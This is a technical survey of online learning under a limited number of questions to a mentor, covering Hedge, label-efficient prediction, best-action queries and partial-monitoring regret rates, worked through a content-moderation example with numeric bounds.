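# Online learning with a limited number of questions: label-efficient prediction and query budgets for agents that ask a mentor

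## Online prediction, regret and the budget of questions

Online learning is the branch of machine learning theory that studies a learner that makes a sequence of decisions and improves as it goes. There is no separate training period, so early decisions count towards the score like all the others. In the textbook version, the learner sees the right answer after every decision. In practice, the right answer often has to come from a person whose time is scarce, so work on label-efficient prediction, and more recent work on agents that ask a human for help, limits the number of rounds in which the learner may ask.

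Suppose a platform must decide whether to flag each of a million posts as harmful, but its human specialists only have time to review 10,000. Russo, Celli and colleagues (2024), in *Online Learning with Sublinear Best-Action Queries*, motivate their model with this kind of content moderation, where review is accurate but scarce and an algorithm has to handle the rest. The number of decisions is the horizon, T = 1,000,000, and the number of reviews is the query budget, k = 10,000, so the system can ask about one post in 100. This budget happens to equal T^(2/3), which grows more slowly than the horizon. With the same exponent, a platform with 100 million posts could ask about 215,000 of them, or roughly one in 464.

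### The protocol

Each round t runs as follows.

1. The environment presents an input xₜ (a post) and fixes the correct answer yₜ without showing it.
2. The learner chooses an action aₜ (flag or leave).
3. The learner incurs a loss between 0 and 1. In the running case the loss is 1 for a wrong decision and 0 for a right one.
4. The learner receives feedback. Under full feedback it sees yₜ in every round; under a query budget it sees yₜ only in the rounds in which it asks.

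The loss in step 3 counts whether or not the learner observes it. For example, a platform that leaves up a harmful post has made a mistake even if no reviewer looks at the post.

The theory makes no statistical assumption about where the answers come from. *Prediction, Learning, and Games* (Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi, 2006), the standard treatment, allows any mechanism, including one that reacts to the learner's past behaviour to hurt it. This is why the environment is usually called the adversary.

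In this literature, the experts are N fixed prediction rules that the learner combines. For example, they could be 100 automatic filters, each of which classifies every post without using up a query. Some may be useless. The person who answers queries might also be called an expert in ordinary speech, but is here called the mentor, a term from *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025). Because the learner already has all 100 predictions for a post, a single answer from the mentor lets it score all 100 filters at once.

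### Regret

With no assumption about the answers, no learner can promise a small number of mistakes. If every filter is bad and the posts follow no pattern, everyone does badly. The theory therefore measures the learner against a benchmark, usually the best single expert in hindsight:

regret = (learner's total loss over T rounds) − (total loss of the best of the N experts).

Other benchmarks are possible. Plaut and colleagues compare the agent with the mentor, who need not be perfect either.

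The usual goal is sublinear regret, meaning regret that grows more slowly than T. The average excess loss per round then goes to zero, so in the long run the learner does as well on average as if it had known from the start which expert to follow. With linear regret, that average would never shrink to zero. Even a learner with sublinear regret can make many mistakes, because it is only compared with the best expert. If the best filter errs on 5 percent of the million posts, it makes 50,000 mistakes. Averaging also gives a disastrous decision no more weight than any other single round, which is a serious defect when some mistakes cannot be undone.

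A deterministic learner cannot reach even this goal. Suppose one expert always flags and another never does. An adversary who can predict the learner's next decision makes the opposite answer correct, so the learner errs a million times. One of the two experts is right at least half the time, so the regret is at least 500,000. In *Agnostic Online Learning*, Ben-David, Pál and Shalev-Shwartz trace this observation to Thomas Cover in 1965. The standard remedy is to let the learner draw its action at random and require the environment to fix yₜ before the draw. Regret bounds then usually concern the expected loss.

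### Hedge

The basic algorithm for combining experts goes by the name of Hedge, or exponential weights. It gives each expert i a weight w(i), starting at 1, and in each round follows expert i with probability w(i)/W, where W is the sum of all the weights. Once it sees the answer, it updates every weight:

w(i) ← w(i) · exp(−η · loss of expert i in this round).

The number η > 0 is the learning rate. Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi prove that with full feedback the expected regret is at most

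ln N / η + ηT / 8.

The proof bounds the total weight W, which starts at N, from below and above. At the end, W is at least the weight of the best expert, exp(−ηL*), where L* is that expert's total loss. So the final value of ln(W/N) is at least −ηL* − ln N. For the upper bound, each round multiplies W by the average of exp(−η · loss) over the learner's random choice of expert. Hoeffding's lemma shows that the logarithm of this average is at most −η times the learner's expected loss in that round, plus η²/8. Summing over T rounds, the final value of ln(W/N) is at most −η times the learner's total expected loss, plus η²T/8. Combining the two bounds and dividing by η gives the result.

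A small η makes the first term large, because the learner is slow to abandon bad experts; a large η makes the second term large, because the learner overreacts to single rounds. The best compromise is η = √(8 ln N / T), and the bound becomes

regret ≤ √(T ln N / 2).

For N = 100 and T = 1,000,000, the bound is about 1,517 more mistakes than the best filter makes, or 0.15 percent of the decisions. The learning rate is about 0.006, so a filter with 100 more mistakes than another has 55 percent of the other's weight, while one with 1,000 more has about 0.2 percent. Increasing the number of filters from 100 to 10,000 raises the bound only to 2,146 extra mistakes.

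These figures are for the expected loss. For the learner's actual loss, Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi add √((T/2) ln(1/δ)) to get a bound that holds with probability at least 1 − δ. At δ = 0.01, this adds another 1,517. They also show that no algorithm can improve the constant in √(T ln N / 2) when T and N are both large. A learner that does not know T in advance can shrink η over time, which roughly doubles the bound.

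All of this presumes a million answers. The moderation system gets 10,000, and the regret it can guarantee is correspondingly larger.

### Realizable and agnostic learning

The bound is much smaller if one of the filters is perfect. The learner can then discard each filter at its first error and follow the majority of those that remain. Each time the majority is wrong, the learner discards at least half of the remaining filters, so after m mistakes at most N/2^m are left. Since the perfect filter is never discarded, m cannot exceed log₂ N. With 100 filters, the learner makes at most 6 mistakes in a million rounds, compared with the general bound of 1,517.

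Learning theorists call a problem realizable when some rule in the learner's class gives the correct answer in every round, and agnostic when they do not assume this. There are many cases in between. If the best of N experts makes L* mistakes and the learner knows L* in advance, Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi's bound on the regret of Hedge is √(2L* ln N) + ln N, which is about 35 for L* = 100 and N = 100.

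Realizability can hold even if the mentor makes mistakes. Plaut and colleagues have their agent predict what the mentor would do, so realizability requires only that the mentor's policy belong to the class of rules the agent considers, however poor that policy is.

### Infinite classes: VC and Littlestone dimension

Many natural classes contain infinitely many rules, so ln N cannot measure their difficulty. Suppose each post has a toxicity score x between 0 and 1, and the class contains the rule "flag if x is at least θ" for every threshold θ. How hard this class is to learn depends on who picks the scores.

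The VC dimension (after Vapnik and Chervonenkis) is the relevant measure when the inputs are random. It is the largest number of inputs that the class can label in every possible way. For thresholds it is 1, because a single score can get either label depending on θ, but no θ flags the lower of two scores without also flagging the higher one.

Against an adversary, the relevant measure of a class of rules is its Littlestone dimension. The definition uses a full binary tree with an input at each node, where the answer at a node determines which input comes next. The Littlestone dimension is the depth of the deepest such tree in which every path from root to leaf agrees with some rule in the class. Informally, it is the largest number of rounds for which an adversary can keep choosing inputs so that each of the two answers still fits some rule in the class.

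For thresholds this number is infinite. The adversary first shows a post with score 0.5. If the learner flags it, the adversary says it should have been left up, so θ lies above 0.5, and the next post has score 0.75. If the learner leaves that one up, the adversary says it should have been flagged, and the next score is 0.625. Each answer halves the interval in which θ can lie, and the learner is wrong in every round even though some threshold fits all the answers. This construction relies on unlimited precision; if θ is restricted to about a million evenly spaced values, the adversary can force only about 20 mistakes.

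Nick Littlestone showed in 1988 that in the realizable case this dimension, d, is exactly the number of mistakes the best deterministic learner makes in the worst case. His algorithm keeps the set of rules that agree with all the answers so far. For a new input, it splits the set by predicted label and predicts the label whose part has the larger Littlestone dimension. After a mistake it keeps the other part, whose dimension is at least one lower than the whole set's, so it makes at most d mistakes. A randomized learner can at best halve this number. As Ben-David and colleagues note, the VC dimension never exceeds the Littlestone dimension, which never exceeds log₂ of the number of rules.

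In the agnostic case, Ben-David and colleagues proved that the best possible regret is of order √(dT), up to a logarithmic factor. Alon and colleagues later removed that factor for two labels, and *Optimal Multiclass Online Regret with Arbitrary Label Spaces* (2026) proved the same rate for any label set, finite or infinite.

### Smooth adversaries

An adversary that can place each score with unlimited precision is an unrealistic model of the people who write posts. A smooth adversary chooses only a probability distribution, which must not be too concentrated, and the input is drawn at random from it. Given a baseline distribution β, such as the uniform one, the adversary is σ-smooth, for 0 < σ ≤ 1, if it gives every set A of inputs a probability of at most β(A)/σ. When σ = 1, the adversary must use β itself, and as σ approaches 0, the restriction disappears.

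The restriction severely limits the adversary in the threshold problem. Let σ = 0.01, and suppose that earlier answers have narrowed θ down to an interval of length 1/1,000. The learner already knows how to classify scores outside the interval, and the adversary can make the next score fall inside it with probability at most 10 percent. When the interval's length is 1/1,000,000, that probability is at most 0.01 percent.

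Haghtalab, Roughgarden and Shetty (2021), in *Smoothed Analysis with Adaptive Adversaries*, showed that the VC dimension governs regret under smoothness, even when the adversary adapts its distribution to the full history. With d now the VC dimension, their agnostic bound is of order √(Td ln(T/(dσ))) + d ln(T/(dσ)), up to further logarithmic factors. For the realizable case, Plaut and colleagues prove regret of order d log T + 1/σ, a result they describe as folklore. For thresholds with σ = 0.01, this is about 14 + 100, times a constant that the theorem doesn't specify, compared with a million mistakes for the same class against the unrestricted adversary.

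From here on, d is the VC dimension if the adversary is smooth and the Littlestone dimension otherwise. The classical forms of both apply to two actions. To handle more, Plaut and colleagues run one copy of the learner per action, each predicting whether the mentor would take that action, and add up the bounds.

### What a budget of k questions means

Under the strictest reading of "10,000 questions", the learner never asks more than 10,000. Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi's label-efficient protocol sets a hard cap of this kind, and so does the model of Russo and colleagues. An easy way to obey a cap of k questions is to pick exactly k rounds at random before the start and ask only in those rounds.

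Proofs are often simpler if k is only the expected number of queries. In the work of Plaut and colleagues, for example, the system asks independently in each round with probability k/T, here 1 percent. The actual number of questions then has a standard deviation of about 100, so the system exceeds its budget of 10,000 in about half of all runs, though rarely by more than 300. To stay within a hard cap of k with probability at least 1 − δ, the learner can follow Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi and lower the probability of asking to (k − √(2k ln(1/δ)))/T. For δ = 0.01, this means planning for about 9,700 questions and holding 300 in reserve. The reserve is a larger share of smaller budgets, about 30 questions for k = 100.

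One can also minimise total loss plus c times the number of queries, where c is the loss assigned to each question. The minimisation then determines the budget, which no longer has to be set in advance. At c = 0.1, ten thousand questions add as much loss as a thousand wrong decisions. Plaut and colleagues considered combining the two objectives in this way but kept them separate because it is unclear how to choose c. They require both the regret and the number of queries to be sublinear in T, so that the agent performs well and gradually stops needing help.

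When the learner gets an answer matters at least as much as how questions are counted. In label-efficient prediction, the learner acts first and asks afterwards. For example, a reviewer who audits a post the next morning can improve later decisions, but the post has already been online overnight. Russo and colleagues study best-action queries, which the learner makes before it acts, so it takes the best action in that round. Plaut and colleagues also have the learner get the answer before acting wherever a mistake could be irreparable.

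Early answers therefore protect the learner in the current round and give it information for later ones, in proportions that depend on what other feedback it receives. In one of Russo and colleagues' settings, the learner sees the losses of all actions after every round, so a query provides only protection. In another, it sees losses only in the rounds in which it queries, so everything it learns must come from the same 10,000 questions.

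## Asking at randomly chosen rounds

The simplest way to use 10,000 reviews is to have the specialists check the first 10,000 posts. If every post is an independent draw from one fixed distribution, this works nearly as well as any other schedule, as Russo and colleagues show for a learner that asks at the start and then sticks with the best action it has found. But an adversary can arrange for a filter to be right on the first 10,000 posts and wrong on the other 990,000, and the learner never finds out. Checking every hundredth post fails too, because the filter can be right on exactly those posts. A learner facing an adversary therefore has to choose its query rounds at random.

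### When one expert is always right

*Some Label Efficient Learning Results* (Helmbold and Panizza, 1997) introduced label-efficient prediction for the realizable case with two possible answers. The learner keeps the filters that have agreed with every answer so far and predicts the majority's answer. If all the surviving filters agree, their answer must be correct, so the learner doesn't ask. Otherwise it asks with probability p = k/T, here 1 percent. Helmbold and Panizza don't count a wrong guess as a mistake if the learner asks in the same round, because in many applications it could wait for the answer before acting.

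The analysis extends the halving argument. Each time the majority is wrong, the learner asks with probability p, and the answer then eliminates at least half of the surviving filters. On average, 1/p − 1 mistakes without a question precede each such elimination, and log₂ N eliminations leave a single filter. The expected number of mistakes is therefore at most

(T/k − 1) · log₂ N,

or about 658 in the running case. With full feedback, the same learner makes at most 6. It now learns from only one mistake in 100, so it makes about 100 times as many.

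A small example shows why asking at random is better than any fixed rule. Suppose three filters and two posts remain, and the learner has one question left. Two of the filters would flag the first post and one would leave it. If the learner is certain to ask, the adversary makes the majority right. The two remaining filters can then disagree on the last post, where the learner has to guess and makes half a mistake on average. If the learner is certain not to ask, the adversary makes the majority wrong, and the learner makes one mistake. If the learner asks with probability 2/3, the expected number of mistakes is at most 1/3, whichever the adversary does. Helmbold and Panizza compute the best probability for every such position. They also prove that with optimal play the expected number of mistakes is the product of T − k and a factor that depends only on N and k.

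The proof of the lower bound divides the T rounds into 3k blocks. In each block, a different filter votes to flag while all the others vote to leave. The adversary secretly picks one of these 3k filters to be perfect. With k questions, the learner has at most a 1/3 chance of asking in the block where the perfect filter votes to flag. If it doesn't ask there, it follows the majority and gets the whole block wrong, so it makes at least 2T/(9k) mistakes on average, or about 22 for k = 10,000.

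The construction needs at least 3k filters, which would be 30,000 here. With only 100 filters, one of them perfect, random asking wastes the budget, because the learner can instead ask only when the surviving filters disagree. Each answer then eliminates at least one filter, so the learner needs at most 99 questions and makes no mistakes on rounds when it doesn't ask. *Adaptive Selective Sampling for Online Prediction with Experts*, by Castro, Hellström and van Erven, develops selective asking for the case without a perfect expert.

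### The label-efficient forecaster

When no filter is perfect, a single error is not enough reason to discard one. *Minimizing regret with label-efficient prediction* (Cesa-Bianchi, Lugosi and Stoltz, 2005) handles this general case by combining a random coin with Hedge. In each round, its forecaster does the following.

1. It follows expert i with probability w(i)/W, as in ordinary Hedge.
2. It flips a coin that comes up heads with probability p = k/T, independently of everything else.
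3. On heads, it asks for the answer, works out every expert's loss, divides these losses by p, and updates w(i) ← w(i) · exp(−η · loss/p).
4. On tails, it leaves all the weights as they are.

The division by p in step 3 is called importance weighting. When a filter errs, its estimated loss is 100 with probability 1 percent and 0 otherwise, which averages to the true loss of 1 but is noisy. The reviewers will see about 500 of a filter's 50,000 errors, give or take 22, each counted as 100, so the filter's estimated total loss has a standard deviation of about 2,200.

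The proof that Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi give in their textbook follows the one for full feedback, with estimated losses in place of true ones. Only the upper bound on the total weight W needs a new argument. Let m be the average estimated loss in a round over the learner's random choice of expert. The inequality exp(−x) ≤ 1 − x + x²/2 shows that the round changes ln W by at most −ηm plus η²/2 times the average squared estimate. No estimate exceeds 1/p, so the average square is at most m/p. Summing over all rounds, combining the two bounds and taking expectations turns the estimated losses back into true ones. Since the learner's expected loss is at most T, the result is

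regret ≤ ln N / η + ηT / (2p).

The second term is 4/p times as large as with full feedback, or 400 times in the running case. The best response is a smaller learning rate, η = √(2p ln N / T), and then

regret ≤ T √(2 ln N / k).

For N = 100 and k = 10,000, the bound is about 30,350 more mistakes than the best filter makes, or 3 percent of all decisions. Under full feedback, the bound is 1,517 more mistakes. Each reviewed error lowers a filter's weight by about 3 percent.

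Dividing the bound by T gives an average regret of at most √(2 ln N / k), which does not depend on the horizon. It is as if the learner had chosen a filter using a sample of k posts. Halving this bound requires four times as many reviews, whether the platform handles a million posts or a billion.

Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi also describe a lazy version in which the learner keeps the same expert until the next question instead of drawing a new one every round. A platform using it would change filters at most 10,000 times in a million posts. The same regret bound holds, but only if the environment fixes its answers in advance. An environment that reacts to the learner could see which filter is in use and make it err until the next review, about 100 posts away on average.

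### Why the square root is unavoidable

Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues also proved a lower bound that matches this rate. In the version for two experts, one filter flags everything and the other flags nothing. The adversary secretly sets the probability that each post is harmful to either 1/2 + ε or 1/2 − ε, where ε = 1/(4√k). In the running case, these probabilities are 50.25 and 49.75 percent.

Ten thousand reviews would turn up about 5,025 harmful posts in one case and 4,975 in the other, with a standard deviation of 50 in both. The counts overlap so much that any learner is wrong about which case it faces with probability at least 0.28, even after all its questions. Following the wrong filter costs 2ε = 0.005 extra mistakes per post. Over a million posts, the expected regret is at least 0.28 × 5,000 = 1,400, or in general

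regret ≥ 0.14 · T/√k.

With full feedback, Hedge's regret on the same two filters is at most 589, so the limited budget at least doubles the regret here.

To get a bound that grows with N, Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi use log₂ N independent biases instead of one. For example, posts could come in log₂ N languages, each with its own bias, and there would be one expert for each possible combination of guesses about the biases. Each review gives information about only one language, so each bias gets k/log₂ N reviews. The resulting bound is 0.0384 · T√(log₂ N / k), which has the same form as the upper bound but a much smaller constant.

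### How slowly the number of questions may grow

If the learner knows the horizon, its average expected regret goes to zero as long as k goes to infinity, however slowly. Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues also studied a stricter goal, Hannan consistency, which requires the learner's actual average regret to go to zero with probability 1 as the number of rounds grows. They showed that a number of questions growing slightly faster than log T is enough. The textbook version requires it to grow faster than log₂ T · log₂ log₂ T.

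The learner divides time into epochs that double in length, starting with a single round, and restarts the forecaster in each. There are about log₂ T epochs in T rounds. For the regret bound to fail in only finitely many epochs, it has to become more reliable over time, which requires the number of questions in epoch r to grow faster than ln r. Adding these up over the epochs gives the condition on the total number of questions.

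The threshold function log₂ T · log₂ log₂ T is about 86 at a million rounds and 212 at a trillion. These values show how the threshold grows, but they would not work well as question budgets. With 86 questions and 100 filters, even the sharpest version of the regret bound allows an average of 16 excess mistakes per 100 posts.

### Converting any full-feedback algorithm

Random asking doesn't depend on Hedge. Plaut and colleagues, who credit the idea to the 2005 paper, prove a version for any algorithm that acts before it sees the answer. Suppose the algorithm's regret over n rounds of full feedback is at most R(n), where R is concave, meaning that each additional round adds no more to the bound than the one before. The learner runs this algorithm in every round but updates it only after a question, as if the other rounds had never happened. If it asks with probability k/T, then

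regret ≤ (T/k) · R(k).

To see why, let K be the number of questions the coin produces. The K rounds with a question form an ordinary full-feedback game, so the regret in those rounds is at most R(K). The coin is independent of the action and the answer in its round, so these rounds are a fair sample of all T rounds, and the expected regret over all T is T/k times the expected regret in the sample. K has mean k, so if R is concave, the average of R(K) is at most R(k) by Jensen's inequality. The argument would fail if the learner could see the answer before acting, because it would then do better in the sampled rounds than in the rest.

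For Hedge, R(k) = √(k ln N / 2), and the conversion gives

regret ≤ T √(ln N / (2k)),

or about 15,170 extra mistakes in the running case. This is half the earlier bound. The algorithm is the same forecaster with its learning rate doubled, and the improvement comes from using Hoeffding's lemma in the queried rounds instead of the cruder inequality. The learner can tune η for k questions without knowing K, because Hedge's bound for a fixed η, ln N/η + ηK/8, is linear in K. Compared with full feedback, the guarantee is now worse by a factor of exactly √(T/k) = 10.

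The conversion also gives a much smaller bound when one expert is perfect (the realizable case). The halving algorithm makes at most 6 mistakes among 100 filters, however many rounds it plays, so R(k) = 6 and the bound is 600 mistakes instead of 15,170. The regret now falls as 1/k instead of 1/√k because a single observed error is enough to rule out a filter. In the general case, the learner has to average over many answers to separate a slightly better filter from a slightly worse one. For cases in between, where the best expert makes L* mistakes, Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi give a bound of order √(T L* ln(NT) / k) + T ln(NT) / k.

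The same method applies to infinite classes. In the realizable case, a class of Littlestone dimension d has R(k) = d, so the regret is at most dT/k. For a threshold restricted to a million evenly spaced values, an adversary can force about 20 mistakes with full feedback. A learner with 10,000 questions makes at most about 2,000. Against a smooth adversary, the bound is of order (T/k)(d log k + 1/σ), where d is now the VC dimension. For thresholds with σ = 0.01, this is about 100 × (9 + 100) = 10,900, times an unspecified constant. Plaut and colleagues later use this learner in an agent that has to avoid catastrophes, which requires the realizable bounds because the general √T bounds are too weak.

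### Best-action queries

A review before publication also prevents a mistake on the post itself. Even if the platform can review only 1 percent of its posts, this can lower the bound on the regret by about a third. Suppose that the platform eventually learns all the answers, for example from user complaints, and that the best filter makes 50,000 mistakes. Hedge then makes at most 51,517. If reviewers decide a random 1 percent of the posts before publication, the expected number of mistakes falls by 1 percent, to at most about 51,000. The best filter's mistakes are still counted without reviews, so the bound on the regret falls from 1,517 to about 1,000.

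Russo and colleagues turn this observation into a general bound. They assume that the environment fixes all losses in advance. Let G be the difference between the best expert's total loss and the total loss of a learner that took the best action in every round. If the learner asks in a random fraction p = k/T of the rounds and otherwise follows Hedge, then

regret with queries = (1 − p) · (regret without queries) − p · G.

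When G is large, the last term saves a lot. When G is small, the best expert is nearly unbeatable in every round. The problem is then close to the realizable case, in which Hedge has little regret to begin with. More precisely, Russo and colleagues show that the regret without queries is at most

(ηG + ln N / η) / (1 − η).

With the learning rate η = k/T, the terms containing G cancel, and the regret is at most T ln N / k for any losses. In the running example, this bound is about 461 mistakes, less than a third of the bound without queries.

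Queries have a multiplicative effect on the regret because they change both the losses and the learning rate. They prevent a fixed share of the losses that the best expert could have avoided, which allows a higher learning rate than Hedge could otherwise use, 0.01 instead of 0.006. The higher rate makes the learner abandon bad experts sooner.

When k is smaller than about √T, a learning rate of k/T is too low to be useful, and the learner does better with the usual one. Leaving out the factors of ln N, the best possible regret with full feedback is therefore of order

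min(√T, T/k).

With k = T^(2/3) queries, it is of order T^(1/3). The lower bound uses two actions that usually have the same loss, so most queries do not help. Its constant is about 1/2,400, so the theorem guarantees just 0.04 mistakes in the running case. The bound therefore establishes only the rate of growth.

If the learner gets feedback only when it asks, it has to estimate losses by importance weighting. The estimates now range up to T/k, so the term ηG in Hedge's bound becomes ηG · T/k. To cancel it, the learning rate has to fall to (k/T)², and the regret bound becomes T² ln N / k². Again leaving out logarithmic factors, Russo and colleagues prove that the best possible rate is

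min(T/√k, T²/k²).

The first expression is the ordinary rate for label-efficient prediction. The two expressions are equal when k^(3/2) = T, or k = T^(2/3), and seeing the answer before acting improves the rate only when k is larger than this. The moderation platform's 10,000 reviews are exactly at this threshold. With the constants and logarithms for 100 filters included, the improvement begins at about 21,000 reviews.

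Beyond the turning point, asking ten times as many questions cuts the bound by a factor of 100, compared with about 3 in ordinary label-efficient prediction. At k = T^(3/4), about 31,600 reviews here, the regret is of order √T, the same rate as for a learner that sees all million answers, but each only after making its prediction.

The following table gives the bounds on expected regret for T = 1,000,000 and N = 100, where k is the expected number of questions.

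| When the learner gets answers | k = 1,000 | k = 10,000 | k = 100,000 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| After acting, only when it asks | 47,990 | 15,170 | 4,800 |
| After acting, only when it asks; one filter is perfect | 6,000 | 600 | 60 |
| Before acting, only when it asks | 47,990 | 15,170 | 461 |
| Before acting when it asks, after acting otherwise | 1,517 | 461 | 46 |

With a budget of k = 10,000, full feedback after each decision reduces the regret bound for best-action queries from 15,170 to 461, so most of the regret comes from lack of information.

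### Keeping to a hard cap

Drawing exactly k rounds in advance, as Russo and colleagues do in the full-feedback case, keeps the learner within a hard cap but is risky if the environment reacts to the learner's behaviour. An adversary that counts the questions knows after the kth that no more will come. If the learner instead decides whether to ask by flipping an independent coin in each round, past rounds don't help the adversary predict whether the learner will ask in the next one.

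When the learner gets feedback only on the rounds where it asks, Russo and colleagues still use a coin flip to decide when to ask, but they hold some questions in reserve. If the learner exhausts its budget anyway, it stops asking. They choose the reserve so that this happens with probability at most 1/T. Such runs therefore add at most T · (1/T) = 1 mistake to the expected regret, even if every decision in them is wrong. Their proof uses Hoeffding's inequality, which does not account for how rare the questions are, and it requires a reserve of about 2,630 questions in the running case. With Bernstein's inequality, which Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi use and which does account for this, a reserve of about 530 is enough for the same one-in-a-million risk.

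A cap on the questions still leaves the regret itself random. Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, their forecaster asks at most k questions and its regret never exceeds

2T √(ln N / k) + 6T √(ln(4N/δ) / k).

For δ = 0.01, the bound is roughly 238,000 extra mistakes, nearly a quarter of all decisions. It has the same rate in k as the expected regret, but its constants are so large that it would give a platform with 10,000 reviews little assurance about any single run.

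## How the available feedback sets the rate of regret

Hedge's regret over T decisions grows like √T when it gets an answer after every decision, and like T/√k when it gets only k answers at random times. Feedback can take many other forms. A platform may pay for each review instead of having a fixed number, or it may learn the truth only about the posts it flags. Partial monitoring is a general theory of such problems. It uses a table of losses and a table of feedback to derive how fast the regret must grow with T.

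### Two matrices

A finite partial monitoring game has a fixed list of actions and a fixed list of outcomes. The loss matrix L gives the loss L(a, y) of action a under outcome y, and the feedback matrix Φ gives the symbol Φ(a, y) that the learner sees. The learner knows both matrices in advance. In each round, the environment fixes an outcome and the learner chooses an action, then sees only the symbol, not the outcome or the loss. The benchmark is the best single action in hindsight, so for now the learner competes with "always flag" and "always leave" rather than with 100 filters.

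Lattimore and Szepesvári (2018), in *Cleaning up the neighborhood*, use the example of a spam filter that can also answer "don't know" at a price c. For content moderation, the same game looks like this:

| Action | Loss if harmless | Loss if harmful | Symbol if harmless | Symbol if harmful |
|---|---:|---:|---|---|
| Leave up (predict 0) | 0 | 1 | blank | blank |
| Flag (predict 1) | 1 | 0 | blank | blank |
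| Pay for a review | c | c | "harmless" | "harmful" |

The reviewer decides the post correctly, so the learner pays c and makes no mistake.

The two prediction actions always produce the same blank symbol. If the learner never asks for a label, a million harmless posts look the same to it as a million harmful ones, and it flags the same expected number F in both cases. Its expected number of mistakes is F if the posts are harmless and 1,000,000 − F if they are harmful, so it is at least 500,000 in one of the two cases. Either always flagging or never flagging would make no mistakes in that case.

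### How the price changes the rate

Suppose a share q of the posts is harmful. The average loss is q for leaving a post up, 1 − q for flagging it, and c for reviewing it. If c is 0, the learner can review every post and have no regret. Lattimore and Szepesvári give a best possible regret of order √T, up to logarithmic factors, when c is positive but at most 1/2, and of order T^(2/3) when c is above 1/2.

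Both rates come from the difficulty of choosing between two actions whose average losses differ by ε. The learner needs about 1/ε² reviews to find out which action is better, and its regret may reach εT if it doesn't. When c is above 1/2, the difficult choice is between leaving and flagging, with q close to 1/2. Each review then adds a fixed amount more loss than a prediction, so finding out adds about 1/ε² to the regret. The adversary does the most damage with ε = T^(−1/3), where the regret is about T^(2/3) whether or not the learner finds out, or 10,000 in the running case.

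When c is below 1/2, a review is the best action for every q between c and 1 − c. The difficult choices are now between predicting and reviewing, where a review's expected loss is only about ε higher than a prediction's. The 1/ε² reviews therefore add 1/ε to the loss in total. The smaller of εT and 1/ε never exceeds √T, which is 1,000 here. *An adaptive algorithm for finite stochastic partial monitoring* (Bartók, Zolghadr and Szepesvári, 2012) sketches this argument for random outcomes.

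A review can have a lower expected loss than a random guess. Lattimore and Szepesvári (2019), in *Exploration by Optimisation in Partial Monitoring*, set the loss from a review at c = 1/4 and consider a learner that randomizes between the two predictions. Suppose it plans to leave a post up with probability 30 percent, flag it with probability 60 percent and review it with probability 10 percent. If it moves 30 percentage points from each prediction to the review, it flags with probability 30 percent and reviews with probability 70 percent. Its expected loss falls by 0.15 whether or not the post is harmful, and it gets seven times as many answers. Their algorithm makes such adjustments by solving an optimization problem in every round. For this game, their regret bound is about 37,700 at a million rounds, so the constant in front of √T is substantial.

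### Local and global observability

The general theory classifies games by whether the learner can estimate the difference between the losses of two actions, and by which actions it has to play to do so. A game is globally observable if the feedback from all the actions together is enough to estimate this difference. It is locally observable if, for any two actions that compete directly to be the best, the feedback from those two is enough.

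The cell of an action is the set of outcome distributions under which it is optimal. Two actions are neighbours if each has a cell of full dimension and the cells share a border one dimension lower. In the moderation game, a distribution is given by the number q, and cells are intervals. At c = 1/4, leaving is best up to q = 1/4, reviewing from there to 3/4, and flagging above that. At c = 0.6, reviewing is never optimal, so its cell is empty, and the cells of leaving and flagging meet at q = 1/2.

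Global observability requires that for all neighbours a and b there is a function w with

L(a, y) − L(b, y) = Σᵢ w(i, Φ(i, y)) for every outcome y,

where the sum runs over all actions i. Local observability also requires w(i, ·) to be zero unless i is a or b, or an action whose losses are a weighted average of theirs. A learner that plays action i with probability p(i) can divide w by p(i), as in importance weighting, to get an estimate that is right on average. It can compare actions that are not neighbours by adding up the differences along a chain of neighbours.

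The loss from leaving a post minus the loss from flagging it is −1 if the post is harmless and +1 if it is harmful. Setting w(review, "harmless") = −1, w(review, "harmful") = +1 and everything else to zero satisfies the equation, so the game is globally observable. At c = 0.6, leaving and flagging are neighbours and neither gives any information, so local observability fails. At c = 1/4, leaving and reviewing are neighbours. Their loss difference is −c on a harmless post and 1 − c on a harmful one, and the symbol from the review is enough to compute it.

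Detailed feedback doesn't guarantee observability. *Partial monitoring* (Bartók, Foster and colleagues, 2013) describes a game with two actions and six outcomes in which the learner can identify four outcomes exactly, but the other two produce the same feedback symbol. The first action is worse than the second by 3 under one of these two outcomes and by 5 under the other, so the learner can't work out the total difference between the actions, and its regret is linear.

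### The classification theorem

Every finite game belongs to one of four classes.

| Class | Condition | Best possible regret | Moderation game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivial | One action is best under every outcome | 0 | Free reviews |
| Easy | Locally observable, not trivial | √T, up to logarithms | Reviews at c = 1/4 |
| Hard | Globally but not locally observable | T^(2/3) | Reviews at c = 0.6 |
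| Hopeless | Not globally observable | T | No reviews |

No finite game has a regret rate between √T and T^(2/3), such as T^0.6, a result that took 17 years to prove. In *Discrete Prediction Games with Arbitrary Feedback and Loss* (2001), Piccolboni and Schindelhauer showed that a game either allows regret of order T^(3/4) · √(ln T) or forces linear regret. In 2006, Cesa-Bianchi, Lugosi and Stoltz improved the first rate to T^(2/3) and showed that no learner can do better in one variant of label-efficient prediction. They also asked which games allow lower regret. Bartók, Pál and Szepesvári answered this for random outcomes in 2011, using a condition called local observability to identify those games. Foster and Rakhlin then designed an algorithm for adversarial outcomes.

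Bartók and colleagues combined these results, but their theorem for adversaries excluded games with an action that is optimal only on the border between other cells. One such game is the moderation game at c = 1/2, where a review is optimal only when exactly half of the posts are harmful. In 2018, Lattimore and Szepesvári extended the theorem to these games and corrected an error in the earlier analysis. Their algorithm plays a borderline action more often when the actions on both sides of the border are likely choices, because playing it at a small fixed rate is not enough for √T regret.

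These are worst-case rates. *Best-of-Both-Worlds Algorithms for Partial Monitoring* (Tsuchiya, Ito and Honda, 2022) gives algorithms that match them up to logarithmic factors and have much lower regret when outcomes are independent draws from a fixed distribution. In that case, if the best action beats every other by at least Δ per round on average, the regret is of order (log T)²/Δ in easy games and (log T)²/Δ² in hard ones. For example, Δ is 0.2 when c = 0.6 and 40 percent of posts are harmful. Regret in a hard game is therefore high mainly when the best two actions are nearly equal.

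### From a price to a budget

In the three-action game, a review replaces the learner's own decision. In label-efficient prediction, the learner decides first and then asks for the answer, so asking adds a loss of c to the loss from any mistake. Asking is therefore never the best action, and the game is hard for every c > 0.

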